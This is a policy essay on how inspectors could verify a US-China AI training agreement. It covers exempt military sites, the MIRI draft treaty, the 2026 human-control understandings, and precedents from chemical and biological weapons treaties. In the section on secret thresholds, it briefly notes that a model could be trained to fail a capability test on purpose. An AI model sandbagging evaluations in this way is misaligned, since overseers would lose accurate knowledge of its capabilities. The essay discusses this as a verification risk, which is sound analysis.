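Suppose the two rivals in the example exempt classified military sites, including the one with 100,000 chips. That site could complete an undeclared training run of 10^26 FLOP every 29 days, even if inspectors accounted for every other chip in the country. The government could then copy the model onto a portable drive, which can hold even a trillion weights, and run it on chips outside the exempt site.

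Exempt submarine fuel is dangerous too, since one reactor may hold enough uranium for several weapons. But to use it in weapons, a government would have to take the submarine out of service, cut the reactor open, and remove and process the fuel, which would then be missing from the reactor. By contrast, a banned training run leaves the chips unchanged, and copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors who took a count later would find nothing missing.

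A limit on the size of the exemption would help. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each state keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as research and protection. For AI, the parties could limit the number of exempt chips so that they could not finish a banned run within a year:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 7,900 chips.

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to about 2,600 chips after the first year. Someone would also have to count the chips at the exempt sites, so those sites would not be completely exempt.

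The parties could also borrow the rule in paragraph 14 that inspections resume when material returns to peaceful use. Under a similar rule for AI, a state could run a model on its declared chips only if it could trace the model to a declared training run. This would keep a secretly trained model off most of the country's chips, but the exempt site could still run it.

### How proposed agreements treat military sites

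*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would monitor how well each country regulates frontier AI training. Under the domestic rules, companies would have to notify their government before a large training run and allow audits of their data centres. A state project exempt from those rules would be missing from the reports the agency relied on.

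Belfield proposes allowing only countries with a certified system to import advanced chips. This would give exporters some power, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while goods on the nuclear export-control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Exporters could refuse to supply countries that kept military sites out of inspection. The threat would work best on countries that have to import their chips, and would have little effect on the United States.

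The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cover military sites. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, and would update its register of them every 90 days. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit the site in the example could reach in about seven hours. For any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state would have to give the treaty's technical body supervised access to the code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China would then have to approve the run in person.

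To protect secrets, the draft would let the technical body use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access at sites that are sensitive for national security. The commentary says that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but that someone still has to verify what their chips do. It adds that different rules for different sites might seem unfair.

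This compromise depends on equipment that does not exist yet. According to the commentary, monitoring devices that could withstand a capable state may be two to five years away, so inspectors would initially need continuous access to the chips. If the available checks were inadequate, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off. A military that refused to admit inspectors might therefore have to shut down its data centre.

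Host governments would probably object even more to how information is shared. The draft requires inspectors to protect a host's secrets, but it also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. Unlike the neutral monitor that Coe and Vaynman suggested, this body would give Beijing everything it learned at an American military site.

The draft repeats the Cold War promises about national technical means but includes cyber operations among them. Such operations would have to comply with international law, which is unsettled on espionage. A host could fear that an air gap, or even ordinary protection against hacking, would count as interference. Negotiators would need to state that a government may defend its computers.

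Challenge inspections under the draft would be faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision, and could face up to 20 inspections a year. But each inspection would need the consent of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. The chemical treaty gives the inspected state no vote, but the draft does not stop a council member from voting on its own case, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own secret site. The two governments might refuse to join without a veto, though it would work much like a national-security exclusion.

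Whistleblowers could make up for some of this. The draft would forbid states to imprison people who report violations in good faith and would have the other parties offer them asylum, terms that would be hard for an intelligence agency to accept.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The understandings the United States and China have reached are much more modest. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House did not define an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

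Neither leader had promised to limit AI development. Before the summit, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned afterwards that the dialogue must not move towards global governance.

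The channel relies on each government to report its own problems. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Rules written for companies might not cover a state project. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. The victim might notice such a break-in without being told, but an accident that stayed inside a classified site would probably remain secret.

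In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Governments could do this without revealing any secret project, and a classified model may never be released.

The understanding that most directly concerns classified systems followed Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview the next day, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which would cover far more than major operations.

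VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this understanding. In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but the quoted words do not mention military operations. In 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing an agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

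Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. The human's role matters because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA. An outside observer could not tell an officer who approves a strike after two seconds from one who has studied it for an hour, and the records that would show the difference are among the most secret an armed force has.

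The promise may still have some value, because neither government wants a machine to start a war by mistake. The two countries could invite each other's officers to watch exercises, much as states did under the Stockholm Document. The officers might see a commander approve each attack, but they could not know whether the commander would do the same in a war.

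## Is state secrecy harder to reconcile with inspection than company secrecy?

Inspectors at an AI data centre could learn company secrets as well as state secrets, although exemptions for military work suggest that state secrets are the main problem. In past negotiations, state secrecy has usually been harder to deal with than company secrecy. In principle it should be easier, because the government that signs an agreement also controls the secrets. The two kinds of secrecy differ in at least five ways that matter to an inspector.

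| | Company secret | State secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can release it?** | The company, or sometimes a court or regulator | The government |
| **Whom does a treaty bind?** | The company, but only through a national law | The government directly |
| **What does exposure cost?** | Sales and a technical lead | Military or intelligence advantages |
| **What does American law say about entry?** | Inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant | The government can open its own site, and the president can refuse |
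| **Who lobbies against access?** | Companies and trade associations | Armed forces and intelligence agencies |

### Why state secrecy might be easier

A government can declassify information about its own AI site, or open the site to inspectors, without asking a private owner. To make a company do the same, the government usually has to pass a law. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, and a majority of both houses must approve any law that puts it into effect, so companies get a second chance to lobby. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that applied it to American companies until October 1998.

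Governments also have more practice at receiving foreign inspectors. The Pentagon had escorted Soviet teams around missile sites for years before chemical inspectors began visiting American companies. A company without that experience has to train escorts, cover its equipment and rehearse. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, reports a Defense Department estimate that this preparation could cost $200,000 to $500,000 per facility, but adds that the figure might be too high.

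### Constitutional limits at private sites

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as individuals against unreasonable searches. Under the *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title of the US Code, the owner of a chemical plant may refuse an international inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government then has to ask a judge for a warrant.

For a routine inspection, the government does not need to suspect the plant's owner of anything. The judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government shows, among other things, that the plant has to report its activities and that inspectors chose it by the treaty's procedures. A challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime.

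An AI agreement could make use of this difference. If it required regular inspections of every data centre above a published size, American officials could probably obtain administrative warrants for them. A private site that a rival merely suspected would be harder to inspect. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the accusing state might have to reveal secret intelligence to establish probable cause, and that the delay in seeking a warrant could make the inspection less effective. If a judge refused the warrant, the United States would not have violated the chemical treaty, in the office's view, because the treaty lets a host respect its constitutional rules on searches. A rival might not accept that exception in an agreement on AI.

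Congress might try to authorise inspections without warrants. The Supreme Court allowed warrantless safety inspections of mines in 1981, because the government already regulated mining closely. In 1987 it set three conditions for such inspections: a substantial government interest, a need to inspect without warrants, and rules that make the inspections certain and regular. Lawyers disagreed about whether even the chemical industry qualified. The case for inspecting AI data centres without warrants would probably be weaker, because they have a much shorter history of federal regulation.

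It might be simpler to make consent to inspection a condition of buying chips. Belfield suggests that governments could let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight. The conditions could include admitting inspectors, although a court might object if a company had to give up a constitutional right. There would at least be few owners to persuade, since Belfield expects international rules to concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest AI companies in the world. By comparison, the United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants in the early 1990s.

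The Fifth Amendment also limits inspections. Employees can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, and the government must compensate owners for property it takes, which may include trade secrets. Some lawyers wanted Congress to promise that prosecutors would not use evidence from chemical inspections in unrelated cases. A similar promise, extended to civil lawsuits, might reassure an AI company that feared inspectors would notice pirated books in its training data.

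Export law can also delay inspectors at private sites. In 1993 the US government took up to six months to license some foreigners to enter an American chemical plant, so the Office of Technology Assessment said Congress would have to exempt inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Foreign inspectors at an AI company would need a similar exemption from deemed-export rules.

### Why state secrecy might be harder

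A government needs no warrant to show inspectors its own computers, but the agencies whose secrets are on those computers may object. American negotiators on the chemical treaty often spoke about trade secrets, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, protecting national-security information was a much greater problem, particularly in challenge inspections of military and intelligence sites. A president can overrule the agencies but would take the blame if a secret got out.

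Criminal penalties also make people at classified sites cautious. An escort who is unsure whether an inspector is allowed to see a wiring diagram will probably refuse to show it, because a mistake could lead to prosecution. At a company, an executive with authority over the secret can decide on the spot.

Companies can put a rough price on the loss of their secrets, so a government can offer them compensation. In a 1992 survey of American businesses, 8 of the 11 chemical companies that replied reported attempts to steal their information, and six of the incidents cost them a total of $86.25 million, though the sample was tiny. Congress later let companies sue the government over damage from chemical inspections. But money is a poor remedy if an inspector learns how to disable a country's air defences. This difference between company and state secrets is smaller for frontier AI, because a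 rival that learned a company's training methods could use them for military models too.

State secrecy also makes it harder for outside experts to check what a government says. In 1979, anthrax from a secret Soviet weapons laboratory killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the laboratory had done offensive work. Ward (2004) recalls in *The BWC Protocol* that Russian diplomats kept blaming the meat even after that. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation at the time.

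For AI, Daley suggests a panel of cleared or jointly trusted experts could test verification methods in secret and publish only its conclusions and how uncertain those conclusions are. This would help, but the public would have to trust experts whose work it could not examine.

### How the chemical industry came to support inspection

After the First World War, American chemical companies lobbied successfully against ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. By 1978 their main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported negotiations on a complete ban. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They preferred to help write the rules rather than accept someone else's. And they expected support for the treaty to improve their public image.

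Winzoski (2011), in *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle*, considers the last reason the most important. The industry's reputation had suffered badly from Agent Orange, a toxic herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and from other scandals of the 1970s and 1980s. Companies later refused to produce a new generation of chemical weapons for the army.

The industry then took part in designing the inspections. A 1989 meeting in Canberra drew about 400 delegates, including representatives of companies that made about 95% of the world's chemicals. The American government also held trial inspections at commercial plants. The third, at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana in 1990, tested a challenge inspection with managed access. The association's president, Fred Webber, told the Senate that the industry had tested the procedures "over and over again", according to the Federation of American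 Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*.

In June 1991 chemical companies asked for more inspections than governments wanted. Most plants that made the listed chemicals were in the West, so the companies proposed random inspections of plants anywhere that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. Western companies would then bear less of the burden, and a violator could not hide its work in an ordinary factory. The American government favoured the idea until it realised that routine inspections would reach some highly sensitive military sites. It then argued for a narrower definition of the plants to be inspected. In this case state secrecy was a greater obstacle to inspection than company secrecy.

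The companies also had commercial reasons to support the treaty, which restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, Webber warned the Senate that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales if the United States did not join. An AI agreement that controlled access to chips could give companies a similar incentive.

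But AI companies would give up more than chemical companies did, because inspectors would have to check the computers that produce their main product. Some AI companies also sell to armed forces and intelligence agencies, and they might lose those customers under an agreement.

### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, regular visits to some declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said no changes could save it. The talks collapsed that summer. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference, according to the Acronym Institute.

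In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley argues mainly that inspections would not work. Relatively few plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they are recognisable, so an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work, and the United States had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites, so inspectors could visit only a small and nearly random selection. Large AI data centres are more like chemical plants in this respect, so the biological case is a less discouraging precedent for limits on training runs.

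Mahley also objected that both company and state secrets would be at risk. Inspectors might infer a company's market and expected profits from the size of its equipment, or learn from a plant's layout why it was efficient. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, which researched protection against germ weapons. If declarations left out sensitive biodefence work, violators could use the same gap to hide weapons, but Mahley said declaring all of it would create a "truly unbearable" risk.

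Mahley usually mentions the two kinds of secrecy together, so it is hard to tell from the statement which mattered more. The American pharmaceutical association opposed routine visits under the protocol. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* notes that the association had supported ratification of the chemical treaty, so drug companies did not reject international inspections on principle.

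In September 2001 The New York Times reported that, as part of the biodefence programme, American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment and copied a Soviet germ bomb, both to study the threat. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001), a journal on chemical and biological weapons, argued that governments would reassure other states if they routinely declared the location and general nature of such work, whereas a leak of the same information could encourage those states to do provocative research of their own.

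Other governments also wanted to protect their secrets. According to Ward, Russia, which he suspected of hiding a weapons programme, wanted to bar evidence from defectors. It also initially wanted only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, to be able to authorise investigations. Pakistan wanted states to be able to refuse an investigation on national-security grounds. Ward concludes that the protocol would have failed whatever the United States did, partly because several developing countries also demanded an end to Western export controls.

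That conclusion seems too strong. Pearson, Dando and Sims point out in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had just accepted the draft as the basis for a final decision. Some of those states might still have blocked the final text, since adopting it required consensus. State secrecy probably did more damage than company secrecy, because it helps explain why several governments resisted, while company secrecy was a serious concern for only a few.

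Experience under a 1992 agreement also suggests that state secrecy is harder to reconcile with inspection than company secrecy. Russian inspectors visited sites belonging to the American drug company Pfizer, but American and British inspectors never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories.

### Can a treaty use a secret threshold?

The classified benchmark that Executive Order 14409 called for could serve as a treaty threshold only if the United States shared it. If the United States and China agreed to declare any model that exceeded a secret score on the benchmark, China could not tell which of its models to declare, or whether American officials had moved the threshold to exempt an American model.

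The two governments could share a threshold with each other and still keep it from the public. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged the coordinates of their missile bases without publishing them. But a shared threshold would be useful only if both sides could test a model against it, and sharing the test is much riskier. The other government could train a model to fail the test on purpose, or use the questions to learn how to attack computers.

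As De Mooy noted of export controls, a threshold can be public while the assessment stays secret. A 2023 American rule on AI chips, for example, gives each chip a score, calculated by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For Nvidia's H100 the score is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

well above the rule's main limit of 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, scores about 2,400. Anyone with the technical specifications can work this out.

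An AI agreement could use a FLOP threshold in the same way to select models for a secret test. De Mooy adds that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the rules will cover the model. A developer can do this with a FLOP threshold but not with one based on the finished model's score.

Harack and colleagues recommend making the testing equipment transparent but keeping the test's content secret. Both governments could examine the computers that ran the test, and each could supply some of the questions without showing them to the other.

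A published threshold can also protect a violator. Russia wanted the biological protocol to set quantities of germs below which inspectors would presume a site innocent. Ward objects that a state could stay below the limit and then grow enough for an attack within days. The chemical treaty avoids this problem by using quantities mainly to decide who must report and admit inspectors. For its most widely used listed chemicals, reporting starts at 30 tonnes a year and inspections at 200, but making any amount for use as a weapon is illegal. An AI agreement could likewise treat 10^26 FLOP as a reason to examine a model, without making every smaller model acceptable.

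### Companies with classified contracts

A company that does classified work at its own data centre has both kinds of secret in one building. The government can release its own information but not the company's trade secrets, and the company cannot release the government's information, so inspectors might need permission from both. A violator could exploit this by moving a banned project to a contractor and using property rights and national security as excuses to delay inspection.

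Suppose a company owns the example site with 100,000 chips and uses 20,000 of them for a classified military contract. If an agreement exempted those chips, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. The company could move the military work to a separate hall with its own network, so that inspectors could examine the other 80,000 chips in the ordinary way. The inspectors would still have to account for the 20,000, perhaps with a device that reported only whether the chips had taken part in a large run.

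The parties would also have to decide who pays. American defence contractors expected the government to reimburse them for preparing for chemical inspections, but companies without such contracts would have considered that unfair. An AI agreement could avoid the dispute by paying all inspected companies on the same terms.

### The United States and China

The same agreement could give inspectors different access in the United States and China. An American company could refuse entry and make the government go to court, while Chinese officials have wide legal powers to make a company cooperate, so in theory inspectors might get into a private Chinese data centre faster. But Chinese officials could use the same powers to classify the company's work, and its managers would be less likely than American managers to contradict their government.

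An agreement could reduce this imbalance by setting the same deadline for admitting inspectors in both countries, whether a judge or a ministry caused the delay. The deadline would have to be short, because a site like the one in the example could finish a run at the threshold during a month of legal argument.

The United States and China might value company secrets differently. The Office of Technology Assessment thought American chemical companies had more to lose from inspections than many foreign competitors, which used older and better-known methods. During the biological weapons negotiations, one delegation said that company secrets concerned only a few advanced countries, while every state had national-security secrets. American AI companies with a technical lead might similarly complain that inspections put them at greater risk, particularly if Chinese competitors already published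 their models' weights. Trading access to classified sites might look fairer, because both governments would be taking a military risk.

### When is each kind the greater obstacle?

Company secrecy is likely to be a greater obstacle than state secrecy if both governments want the agreement to succeed and the sites do only commercial work. Owners could delay inspections in court, especially those based on suspicion, but Congress could prevent much of this delay by providing for regular inspections, compensation and rules written with the companies' help.

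State secrecy is probably the greater obstacle at sites that are also used for military or intelligence work, or whose existence is secret. It would also be the greater obstacle if a government was unsure it wanted the agreement, because the government could block inspections without having to convince a judge. A government that strongly wanted to prove its compliance could open a classified site used only for training more easily than a reluctant company's data centre.

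Better equipment could make both kinds of secrecy less of an obstacle to inspection. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and they look for methods that protect both corporate and state secrets. They think states could verify rules on computing in data centres after a few years of serious effort, by installing special-purpose devices in those centres and building a separate data centre that both sides had checked. A government could require companies to install the devices, but at a classified site its own security officials would have to accept them.
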